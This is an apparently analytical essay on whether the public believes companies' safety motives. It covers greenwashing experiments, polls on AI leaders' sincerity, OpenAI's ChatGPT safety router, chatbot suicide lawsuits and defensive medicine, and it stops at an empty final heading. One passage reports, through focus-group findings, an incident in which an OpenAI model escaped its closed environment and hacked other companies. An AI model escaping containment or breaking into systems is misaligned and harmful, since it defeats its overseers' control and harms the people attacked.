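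Makov and Newman reported a similar effect for environmental measures in 2016. According to Collins's *Environmentally Conscious Advertising Can Backfire*, they showed 463 people one of two real advertisements for Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company known for its environmentalism. One told customers "Don't buy this jacket" and the other was conventional. Each ad came with a mock newspaper article about how Patagonia had gained either money or reputation. Patagonia's average rating was 5.4 out of 9 among people who saw the plea to buy less and then learned that it had been profitable, compared with 6 to 6.3 in the other three combinations.

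People may judge a company harshly for making money by urging them to buy less, either because they dislike profit from good deeds or because the company looks as if it never meant what it said. *The role of deception in stimulating negative evaluations* reports five studies that favour the second kind of explanation, in which people object when a company's actions differ from what its stated policy implied.

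If people object to the profit itself, the hotel will lose some goodwill over the savings however it words the card, but if they object to deception, it only needs to avoid implying that it saves nothing. The Gap result is harder to explain by deception, because the company had openly pledged half the profits and participants read nothing to suggest that it had kept more. People may well object to both profit and deception.

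The type of company may also matter. Løhre and colleagues suggest that talk of profit may be more jarring from Patagonia than from an oil company, which people expect to pursue profit.

### After a claim turns out to be false

Besides stating motives, which are hard to check, many companies make claims that people can check. In *Different shades of green deception*, Koch and Denner (2025) told 256 people in Germany that a publisher had promised to use 90% recycled paper. A second article then gave the true figure.

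| Recycled paper actually used | Credibility (out of 7) | Image (out of 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| 86% | 3.45 | 4.24 |
| 54% | 2.33 | 3.34 |
| 23% | 1.99 | 3.16 |

The publisher lost 1.45 points of credibility when it missed the target by four percentage points, about half of what it lost when it missed by 67. The experiment also described the publisher as either a popular or an unpopular employer. The popular one was more credible throughout, but it lost just as much credibility when it broke its promise. This doesn't quite test whether a record of honesty helps, since a company can treat its staff well and still mislead its customers.

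Participants also rated whether the publisher had "acted with the right intentions" and tried to do something good. Koch and Denner use these ratings to measure how far people rationalised the publisher's behaviour, but the ratings can also be read as a rough measure of perceived goodwill. They averaged 5.04 out of 7, while credibility averaged only 3.22. Participants seem to have thought the publisher meant well but still not believed it. This fits the earlier distinction between benevolence and integrity, and suggests that a company can't repair a false safety claim just by persuading people that it cares.

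Distrust of a company does not necessarily lead people to demand regulation. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults, chosen to match the voting population. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary measures, either by retailers to reduce plastic waste or by car importers to sell cleaner cars. A third read the same description followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing.

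People who read the accusation rated the voluntary measures as less effective than those who read the neutral text did, by 0.68 points on a 7-point scale. The accusation had no reliable effect on support for new laws. Even compared with people who had read only the companies' side, those who read the accusation were 0.16 points more in favour of compulsory reporting, a difference that could easily be chance, and no more in favour of laws to cut the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars.

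Kolcava suggests that many people had already made up their minds, especially about plastic, where support for regulation was high from the start. People on the political right, who initially favoured regulation less, changed their views somewhat more.

The accusation in the retail version also argued directly that paper packaging is no better for the environment than plastic, and readers may have believed it. The drop in perceived effectiveness therefore doesn't show that people think a measure is useless once they doubt the motive. As with the annoyed hotel guests, the complaint about honesty came with a complaint about whether the measure worked.

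Kolcava also treats profit as a possible reason to believe a company. Everyone knows that companies want money, so a promise to protect the environment should be more credible if keeping it is profitable. People can rely on such a promise while still discounting the company's stated motive. Most of the experiments measured judgments of motives or general impressions, so they would have missed this kind of reliance.

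### From environmental claims to safety claims

None of these experiments tested a safety motive. The basic pattern probably applies to safety too, because discounting is not specific to environmental motives. The damage from false factual claims probably also applies, since a company that overstates how many of its products it has tested for safety is making the same kind of false claim as the publisher made about its recycled paper.

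It is less clear that people would react to the motives themselves in the same way. The measures in these experiments, such as an oil company storing its carbon dioxide, took nothing away from the participants. Safety measures often take something away, such as a diving board or a daily change of towels, and people who are annoyed at the loss may look harder for a selfish reason. If van Prooijen and colleagues are right about suspicion, admitting to the savings would help most in that situation. On the other hand, safety measures often protect the customer personally, while the benefits of lower emissions are spread across the world, so a guest who feels safer may not much mind that the hotel saves money too.

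People may also expect safety as a minimum. An oil company that invests in carbon capture for profit has still done more than the minimum. But a hotel that says it installed sprinklers to lower its insurance premium might sound as if it wouldn't have protected its guests from fire without the saving.

Safety claims are also often harder to check. Anyone with access to the publisher's records can work out how much of its paper was recycled, but a hotel can't show how many infections it prevented among its guests. Most environmental claims flatter the company, but a safety justification may involve admitting that its own product is dangerous, which seems to be against its interest.

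An experiment on the towel card would be fairly easy to run. Guests could read that the hotel had stopped changing towels because of infection, to save money, or for both reasons, and the hotel could offer half of them fresh towels on request. The researchers would need to ask separately whether guests believed the stated reason, thought the measure worked, and would stay there again.

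## How many people doubt the sincerity of AI companies

We need surveys to find out how many people suspect real companies, because experiments on invented ones can't show this. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are a good subject for these surveys because the heads of several have warned that the technology they are building could be catastrophic. They include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Elon Musk, who owns the maker of Grok. Their warnings may be sincere, but they may also be good publicity because they make the companies' products seem powerful.

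Polls on this subject cover at least four questions: whether people trust the companies, whether they think the warnings are sincere, whether they believe the danger is real, and whether they want outsiders to control the companies. A person's answer to one doesn't determine their answers to the others. For example, someone can think Altman sincerely fears AI but is wrong about the danger, or that AI is dangerous but Altman says so only to sell more of it.

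Two polls from September 2026 together cover all four questions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll for which the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also a national poll of adults, appeared on 30 September.

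| Question | Politico poll | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do people trust the leaders of AI companies? | – | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or not at all |
| Are the leaders' warnings sincere? | About half say yes, 26% say they are marketing | – |
| Is the danger real? | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 73% are concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
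| Should anyone restrain the companies? | 48% would pause development, 31% would continue | 86% support independent safety standards even if they slow development, 9% oppose them |

Among people who took a side on sincerity, believers outnumbered sceptics by about two to one. But roughly a quarter of the sample took neither side, so *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) goes too far in saying that the public is "by and large" buying what AI leaders say. It bases this on the 48% who want a pause, but they were answering a different question. People can also believe in the danger without relying on the leaders' word. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and only about half thought the warnings were sincere, at least one adult in eight saw the risk without considering the warnings sincere.

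The 26% figure probably undercounts the people who suspect a commercial interest, because it covers only those who chose the answer describing the warnings as "marketing to make AI products appear more powerful or important". Someone who thought the leaders wanted regulations that would hurt smaller rivals had no obvious answer to choose. The news reports also don't mention an option for people who thought the leaders believed their warnings and also profited from them.

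Many Americans seem to think AI companies have mixed motives. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults to say yes or no to each of four possible reasons why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Seventy-eight per cent said the companies wanted more power for themselves, and 71% said they wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% said yes to both. Safety wasn't among the four reasons, but people who see mixed motives in how companies promote AI could well see them in the companies' safety warnings too.

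The poll's timing may also have led more people to believe the leaders. According to Landymore, an Anthropic researcher had quit the week before, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives" and saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. As a departing critic, the researcher had little reason to help with Anthropic's marketing. Amodei then published an essay urging the top American AI companies to slow down together, which Musk and Altman endorsed.

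### Believing a warning from someone you distrust

About half of Americans think AI companies' safety warnings are sincere, yet three quarters have little or no trust in the people who give them.

If a hotel manager tells guests that the diving board is dangerous, they will probably believe it, because the manager has no obvious reason to criticize the hotel's own pool. Then they will wonder why the board is still there. The more sincere the manager seems, the worse the decision to leave it up looks. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the warning may make the manager seem honest, while the diving board raises doubts about benevolence or ability.

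People do seem to doubt safety claims about AI when those claims coincide with commercial interests. In spring 2026, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions aloud. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports that Musk's warnings "landed with many respondents", but that a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk. Several people pointed out, without prompting, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. Musk is an awkward test case, though, because opinions of his AI products depended heavily on what people already thought of him.

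The two September polls also suggest that many people distrust the leaders but accept their warnings. If both samples represent the same public, at least 48% of adults distrust the leaders without calling their warnings marketing, because 74% distrust the leaders and only 26% chose marketing. Some of that 48% were undecided about the warnings, but only about a quarter of the public was undecided, so the rest must have accepted them.

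Much of the distrust may have nothing to do with warnings. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, describes a survey of 1,048 American adults in May. The criticisms of AI companies that respondents agreed with most often were that their products spread misinformation (39%) and threaten jobs (38%). A smaller share (33%) agreed that the companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks". That is nearly the opposite of accusing them of exaggerating the danger for publicity, but either complaint would lower a company's score on a question about trust.

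The level of distrust also depends on what the poll asks people to trust. Laughlin reports that in April 2026, Americans who trusted a leading AI brand to do the right thing outnumbered those who distrusted it by an average of 8.5 points. When Morning Consult asked whether AI companies could be trusted to use AI responsibly, distrust exceeded trust by 14 points. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked about the companies' leaders, distrust exceeded trust by 50 points.

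Part of this gap comes from people who have no opinion. On average, 58% gave no opinion of a given brand, and for Anthropic the figure was nearly three quarters, but only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents did not say how much they trusted AI leaders. Many of the people who distrust "the leaders of AI companies" could therefore be judging an industry whose companies they hardly know. A company that gives an honest reason for a safety measure will still face that distrust.

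### What people want done about the companies

People can want outside control of AI companies without doubting the companies' sincerity, just as a hotel guest can fully trust the manager and still want a fire inspection. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 24% of adults had at least some trust in AI leaders and 86% supported independent standards, so at least 10% held both views. Similarly, at least 11% supported the standards although they were not concerned about human survival.

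Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Most Democrats (80%) and most Republicans (58%) said too little. The overall figure had been 65% in the spring, a difference small enough to be chance. Annenberg didn't ask whether AI companies were sincere or trustworthy, so these results aren't evidence that people doubt them.

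YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in late 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Companies rarely publish such poor results about their own industry, but this one supports Anthropic's proposal for mandatory independent testing of advanced AI.

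Support for outside checks also looks weaker when people have to set priorities. Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest and let people pick three answers. Independent watchdogs with real power got 29%, well behind legal liability for harm (47%) and putting safety ahead of growth (44%). The 86% in the Quinnipiac poll only had to approve of a single proposal. People also disagree about who the outsiders should be. In a poll published by Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies how companies behave, 23% wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates food and drugs to monitor AI safety, which made it the most popular choice. An industry coalition of AI leaders came second with 18%, and 20% weren't sure.

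*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to test how trust in the AI industry, perceived risk from AI and support for slowing its development are related. People who trusted the industry less tended to see more risk and to be keener on slowing down. When trust and perceived risk were analysed together, perceived risk predicted support for slowing down much more strongly than trust did (standardised coefficients of 0.49 and -0.14). If that still holds, the demand for restraint comes more from fear of the technology than from suspicion of the companies. But the survey measured all three attitudes at the same time, so it can't show which led to which.

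### Safety over profits

One question in the industry trust score is closely related to pretexts. People were asked whether they trusted the makers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to "put safety over profits", with OpenAI given as an example. Bullock and colleagues coded "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, and report an average of 3.19 with a standard deviation of 2.40.

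The average and standard deviation imply that about 49% of people answered "no", 22% "yes" and 29% "not sure", the only three possible answers. The average is 0.81 below the midpoint, and "yes" and "no" are each 3 points from it, so "no" led "yes" by 27 percentage points. The standard deviation implies that about 71% chose one or the other.

In mid-2023, about half the public did not trust the makers of language models to put safety first. That is a larger share than the 26% who called the warnings marketing, but this judgment is also easier to reach, because it is about what a company would do when safety and profit conflict. Hotel D cared enough about infection to adopt a measure that cost it nothing, but would have dropped the measure once it became expensive. Someone could not trust such a company to put safety first and still accept that its warnings were sincere.

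In Morning Consult's survey in May 2026, only 13% of respondents agreed that AI companies "are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products". Similarly, 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, while 31% agreed that the companies prioritise profit over the public good.

Laughlin reports only how many people agreed with each statement on a long list, not how many disagreed, so the results do not show that 87% doubt the companies' sincerity. Few statements of any kind drew much agreement. The most popular compliment, that AI companies make information easier to access, got 31%. At least 60% of people agreed neither that the leaders were trustworthy nor that the companies were "run by people who are not trustworthy". The format may also explain why only 20% agreed that AI posed a real risk of ending civilisation, when 63% in the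 Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. Agreement with the statement about profit fell from 49% in 2023 to 31% in 2026, but for the same reason this does not mean that suspicion has eased.

### Warnings compared with a real incident

If many people distrust AI companies' leaders, quoting those leaders may be a poor way to convince the public that AI is dangerous. Engagious, a research firm, found some evidence of this while looking for messages that would win support for AI regulation. It ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script.

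In late July 2026, Engagious tested a script that used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, what had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real to conservatives as well as liberals.

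The result is believable, since an incident doesn't depend on anybody's motives for talking about it. But it is weak evidence of how much difference the incident made. Engagious gives no participant numbers, and focus groups are usually small. No group in August heard the old script, so the participants may simply have differed from those in July. Engagious also replaced the script's claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, and added an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Either change could have made listeners more receptive.

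The July result also doesn't show why the conservatives were unmoved. They may have thought the company heads were insincere, or sincere but wrong. Engagious's remark that the risks no longer looked like "implausible cases of fearmongering" could fit either view. Participants in both rounds also supported specific rules such as government testing, and in July they did so whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

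### Whether people believe the reason for a restriction

All these surveys concern AI companies in general or their warnings about AI, whereas a safety justification gives a reason for a particular measure. Anthropic, for example, at first withheld its Mythos-class models from the public, saying their ability to find weaknesses in software made them too dangerous. In June 2026 it released one with new safeguards, just over a week after confidentially filing to go public, as Fortune (2026) reported.

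Neither the Politico poll nor Quinnipiac's figure for trust measures how many people believed the reason for withholding Mythos. Somebody who believes that Amodei sincerely fears human extinction may still think that Anthropic held Mythos back for publicity, while a person who dismisses talk of extinction as marketing may find it believable that a company would keep a hacking tool away from criminals.

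No published survey seems to have measured how many people doubt that AI companies are sincere when they cite safety. Pollsters have asked about social media companies' motives for removing posts, and Slingshot Strategies recorded praise across party lines for Anthropic's refusal of certain military uses, but people can approve of a refusal without believing the company's reason for it. To measure doubt, pollsters could describe one restriction and what the company stood to gain from it, then ask whether the company imposed it for safety, for the gain or for both. They would also need to offer a "don't know" option, which might well be the most common answer because so few Americans have an opinion of Anthropic.

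## Safety measures suspected of saving money or limiting liability

ChatGPT users have argued for more than a year about why OpenAI switches the model that answers them. They first argued about a change that OpenAI presented as a convenience, and only later about safety.

### The router that came with GPT-5

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed the menu from which ChatGPT's users had picked a model. Altman said the menu had been a "very confusing mess". Goldman (2025) explained in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that GPT-5 was a network of models, and that a program called a router now selected which one would answer. Some of the models were weaker and cheaper to run. The stronger, more expensive ones were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying.

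Many users found GPT-5's answers short and dull, and the router malfunctioned on launch day. Landymore's *There's a Compelling Theory Why GPT-5 Sucks so Much* reported a theory from The Register, a technology news site, that GPT-5 was mainly a way to save money on computing. Some evidence supported this, since keeping many old models online is expensive and OpenAI had withdrawn them all at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that users had no reason to let a company choose for them, since platforms will push people to the cheapest option whenever they can. The columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but many Reddit users had reached the same conclusion.

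OpenAI's figures suggest that the router raised costs rather than saving money. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said shortly after the launch that the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. Most people had never used the model menu, so the router gave them expensive answers they wouldn't have asked for. It could still have saved money on the minority who used to pick an expensive model every time. OpenAI hasn't published the message counts that would show whether its total costs rose or fell. The critics therefore had little evidence that the router saved money, though they were probably right that withdrawing the old models did.

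OpenAI gave way within days and brought back GPT-4o, the model users missed most, for paying customers. It also added manual settings, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* describes. Altman said ChatGPT would start showing which model had answered. Subscribers could reasonably think they had won back the choice of model and the right to know which one they were using.

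### The safety router

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

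By late September, subscribers had noticed that another model sometimes answered them instead of GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 28 September that OpenAI was testing a safety router that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the router worked message by message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

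This already went beyond acute distress, and users reported that the router covered even more. The Decoder describes a technical review by one user, confirmed by others, in which harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety", as did questions about the chatbot's own persona. Messages that might be asking for something illegal seemed to go to another model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini". ChatGPT did not notify users of either switch.

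Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the switching off. One user complained of "secret safety routers and a model picker that's now basically UI theater". A Plus subscriber wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, that long chats got stuck on the restricted model whatever the topic. Support staff had said this was part of the safety test, but the subscriber suspected a bug. If the subscriber's account is accurate, it conflicts with Turley's description of a temporary switch, unless the router kept reacting to something earlier in the chat.

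In November, OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1 and received more than 1,200 comments, most of them critical. The Decoder reports that people had triggered the router by venting about work or describing violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. It also cautions that the forum mostly attracts keen, technically minded users, while most ChatGPT users never explore its different models.

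### What each explanation predicts

OpenAI may have built the safety router to protect users, to save money or to reduce its exposure to lawsuits. Each motive would lead it to build a somewhat different router.

| | Protecting users | Saving money | Limiting liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which messages move | Those that suggest someone is at risk | Those that are expensive to answer, on any topic | Those that would look bad in court |
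| To which model | The one that handles distress best | The cheapest that users will tolerate | The most cautious |
| Cost per answer | May rise | Falls | May rise, if lawsuits would cost more |
| Are users told? | Usually, unless a notice would do harm | Preferably not | The policy is public, but each switch need not be |

The topics that get moved to a cheaper model are the best evidence against the savings explanation. A company would save more by moving long programming sessions than by moving complaints about somebody's boss.

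Even a fairly accurate router genuinely built for safety would move many harmless messages, so moving them doesn't disprove the safety explanation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, which is 500 in a million. If a router caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest (both rates are invented for illustration), it would move 450 messages with these signs and almost 10,000 without them, so about 96% of the messages it moved would be harmless. The rerouting of questions about the chatbot's persona is harder to explain as error, though OpenAI may have had in mind users who had come to believe that ChatGPT was conscious.

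Whether the new models were cheaper depends on which one took over. The table gives a rough comparison based on OpenAI's prices for developers. It assumes that the model reads 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes 300 for each message, and that reasoning adds another 1,000, which OpenAI charges for as part of the answer.

| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Price of one answer |
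| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | 0.80 cents |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | $1.25 / $10 | 0.55 cents |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | $1.25 / $10 | 1.55 cents |
| GPT-5 mini with reasoning | $0.25 / $2 | 0.31 cents |

If OpenAI sent distressed GPT-4o users to GPT-5-thinking, as it announced, each of those answers cost it nearly twice as much. But users mostly documented being switched to other models. One of these, "gpt-5-chat-safety", has no public price, but if it costs about as much as ordinary GPT-5, the switch saved money. By November, some answers were labeled "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", which suggests a small, cheap model. Prices aren't the same as running costs, so they can't prove that OpenAI saved money, but the expense of reasoning models isn't a sufficient reason to dismiss its critics.

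Even so, if the router moved about 1% of messages from GPT-4o to the small model, as in the example above, OpenAI would have saved well under 1% of the cost of answering messages. It is hard to believe that a company would anger its paying customers to save so little. An auditor with access to the router's logs could replace these guesses with counts.

OpenAI's failure to notify users is more awkward for the company. It had announced the router in advance but described a narrower one, and users had to ask or experiment to find out when it was active. A notice might put off someone in distress, who may not want to hear that a program has flagged them. But Turley's statement didn't give that reason, and the label on the November answers shows that some form of notice was possible.

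The lack of an opt-out is weak evidence of a company's motive. The people who most need protection may be the most likely to switch it off, so a company could refuse an opt-out either to protect them or to avoid lawsuits.

On this evidence, saving money was at most a side benefit of the safety router. It is much harder to separate a safety motive from a liability motive, because either would explain why OpenAI would tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing one suicidal user.

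### Why the August dispute made September worse

Users who encountered the safety router in September had recently seen OpenAI take away their models, call this an improvement and then back down. Many had concluded that the company replaced good models with cheap ones and hid it, so they already had an explanation when an unfamiliar model began answering in place of GPT-4o. They were less ready to believe OpenAI was sincere, as they would be with a company already caught using a pretext, although nobody had proved that the first router was one.

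The safety router also undid the two concessions that had ended the August dispute. A subscriber could select GPT-4o and get a different model, and couldn't easily see when that happened. Even someone who fully accepted the safety reason could reasonably complain about paying for one model and receiving another without notice.

Most of the September complaints were about control, secrecy and worse answers, and relatively few were about cost. It is therefore hard to say how much of the anger came from disbelief in OpenAI's safety reasons. Some people probably thought OpenAI was sincere but patronising.

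### The router's removal

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its $5 plan. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in the new series, unless they asked for reasoning. OpenAI wrote in its release note that the change was "to maximize choice", but Gizmodo attributed it to cost-cutting in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

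Critics had described both the router's introduction and its removal as cost-cutting. Both claims can be true only if they apply to different users. For free users, who had rarely chosen reasoning models before the router, the evidence better supports the claim that removing it in December cut costs. The Decoder, citing a report in WIRED, says the router had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because many didn't want to wait minutes for an answer.

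OpenAI also removed the safety routing for these users, saying they no longer needed it because GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks. If the cheap model handled distress as well as the expensive one, users lost no protection. But the decision also looks like what hotel D would do when the safe course began to cost it money. OpenAI could have kept switching models only for messages that showed signs of acute distress, which would have affected few messages. Comparing the two models on such messages would show whether it should have.

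OpenAI has handled later changes more gently. When it replaced the default model again in May 2026, it let paying users keep the old one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI has also developed "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to a later one in rare, high-risk situations.

### The lawsuits

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. *Raine v. OpenAI* was the first wrongful death suit against the company. Ten months earlier, Megan Garcia had brought a similar suit against Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

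| Date | Legal event | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | |
| Early August 2025 | | OpenAI adds a warning about overuse of ChatGPT |
| Late August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI outlines plans for users in crisis |
| September 2025 | | OpenAI announces parental controls and tests the safety router |
| October 2025 | | Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chat for minors |
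| January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI | |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | |

OpenAI's plans followed the Raine suit within days, which suggests that the suit at least affected their timing. That doesn't show that OpenAI acted out of fear of damages, because a company also learns from such a suit that someone died and how its product was involved, and a company that cared only about its users would act on that information too. OpenAI also said it was already working on the problem. The August warning supports this, as does OpenAI's withdrawal in the spring of an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse destructive emotions. But both steps came after the Garcia suit, when every chatbot company already knew what it might face.

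The delay is more telling at Character.AI, which announced its ban a year after Garcia sued. The ban therefore can't have been a prompt response to news of the danger. The company had first tried milder measures, including tools for parents and reminders of time spent, but these may not have been enough. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes Kentucky's claim that in 2025, after the first suit, the service's chatbots were still encouraging users to starve or injure themselves.

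Character.AI was fairly open about the pressure it faced. Its announcement, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2025), cited news reports and "questions from regulators" about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers. Fortune (2025) reports that the company also hoped to set a precedent that "prioritizes teen safety". Van Prooijen and colleagues' experiments on carbon capture suggest that a company already under suspicion should give both kinds of reason, as Character.AI did.

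### How liability can make safety pay

A critic who shows that a company adopted a safety measure for fear of lawsuits has found a commercial interest, but the law created that interest on purpose. Preventing harm becomes profitable when a company must pay for the harm it causes.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a chatbot company $1 million a year and spare its users $3 million in harm. A company that cares only about money would skip it if nobody could sue. If it expects to pay for all the harm, it will install the safeguard and save $2 million. Its motive is entirely commercial, but its users are as safe as they would be if it had acted out of concern for them.

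The mechanism depends on the company expecting to pay damages. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell lists reasons a company may not pay, including that victims may never sue and the company may not have enough money. If only a quarter of the harm in the example led to damages, the company would expect to pay $750,000 and would save money by leaving the safeguard out. Suicide cases are especially uncertain because a family has to find the conversations and persuade a court that they contributed to the death.

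Liability can also make a company too cautious. Suppose a safeguard costs the company $1 million and blocks conversations worth $5 million to users, but prevents $3 million of harm for which the company would be liable. The total cost is $6 million, twice the harm prevented, but the company has reason to adopt the safeguard because it compares only its own $1 million cost with the $3 million it would owe. Users usually can't sue because a chatbot was too cautious, but if enough of them leave, the company will bear part of that loss.

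Some of the complaints about ChatGPT fit this pattern. On Reddit, neurodivergent people and people under stress said they had used it to organise their thoughts or get through the day, and that the safety router now interrupted them with wary, impersonal replies. Nobody has measured how much those conversations helped, or how much harm some of them might have done.

A company can also reduce its liability without making anyone safer. A hotel that puts up a "dive at your own risk" sign but keeps the diving board hopes to shift the blame to its guests. Responding to criticism of the site's characters, a Character.AI spokesperson told Gizmodo that it had "prominent disclaimers in every chat" saying the characters weren't real. The disclaimers may help an adult who has briefly lost track, but they seem unlikely to help a lonely teenager who knows the character is fictional and is attached to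 it anyway. OpenAI's answer to the Raine complaint likewise cited its terms of use, which forbid minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from bypassing its safeguards.

Private lawsuits also tend to neglect harms that are spread thinly or have no clear victim, such as people gradually losing the habit of thinking for themselves. State governments can sue over some of these harms. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states' complaints include violence, suicide, harm to critical thinking, and the collection of children's data.

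### Evidence from defensive medicine

Doctors have faced lawsuits for much longer than chatbot companies have. Defensive medicine means ordering tests or avoiding patients mainly to reduce the risk of being sued. Researchers have tried to measure how common it is and whether patients benefit.

For *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005), Studdert, Mello and colleagues surveyed 824 doctors in Pennsylvania, where malpractice insurance had become very expensive. Of these doctors, 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Among those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had ordered a scan that wasn't clinically necessary. Of all the doctors surveyed, 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems. Doctors who were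 angry about their premiums had some reason to exaggerate, so these figures are probably too high.

Records of actual treatment suggest a smaller effect. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, compared elderly Americans with serious heart disease in states that had and had not limited malpractice liability. Reforms that directly reduced the liability pressure on doctors lowered hospital spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared American soldiers, who could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who could. Immunity from lawsuits lowered the intensity of hospital care by about 5%, and patients did not do measurably worse.

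A modest share of medical care seems to protect doctors from lawsuits more than it helps patients, but liability also has benefits. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied five states that capped some kinds of malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. After the caps, hospital patients there suffered more preventable injuries than patients in comparable states. Liability apparently discourages carelessness but also encourages waste, which would explain why both sides of this debate can cite good studies.

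The comparison between doctors and chatbot companies has limits. Doctors lose little by ordering unnecessary scans because insurers pay for most of them, whereas a chatbot company that annoys its users may lose their subscriptions. That should make the company less defensive than a doctor. But a doctor can examine the patient, while a company has to guess from a few lines of text who is in danger or under 18, which makes broad restrictions more attractive. Character.AI's ban resembles the decision by some doctors to stop seeing complicated patients. It may have been the right decision, but it withdrew the service from every minor, including those the service had never harmed.

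### What the ban cost Character.AI

Losing users isn't always expensive for a company that loses money on them, so Character.AI's ban may have been less of a sacrifice than its user numbers suggest. SiliconANGLE put the minors at about 10% of the company's 20 million users. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, said that earlier protections had already driven away much of the under-18 audience and that more would leave.

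Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures that the company later gave a bankruptcy court. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. If minors accounted for a tenth of both, removing their chats would have saved about $1 million and lost at most $530,000 in revenue each month.

This estimate is rough. The company may have been paying for computing capacity it couldn't give back, teenagers may have chatted more or less than adults, and investors value a large audience even when it loses money. Still, the ban could have improved the company's finances as well as reduced its legal risk. If so, it is weaker evidence of concern for teenagers than it first appears. The ban may still have protected them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot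 Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how well the company could check ages, though child safety advocates praised the move.

### Both companies in late 2026

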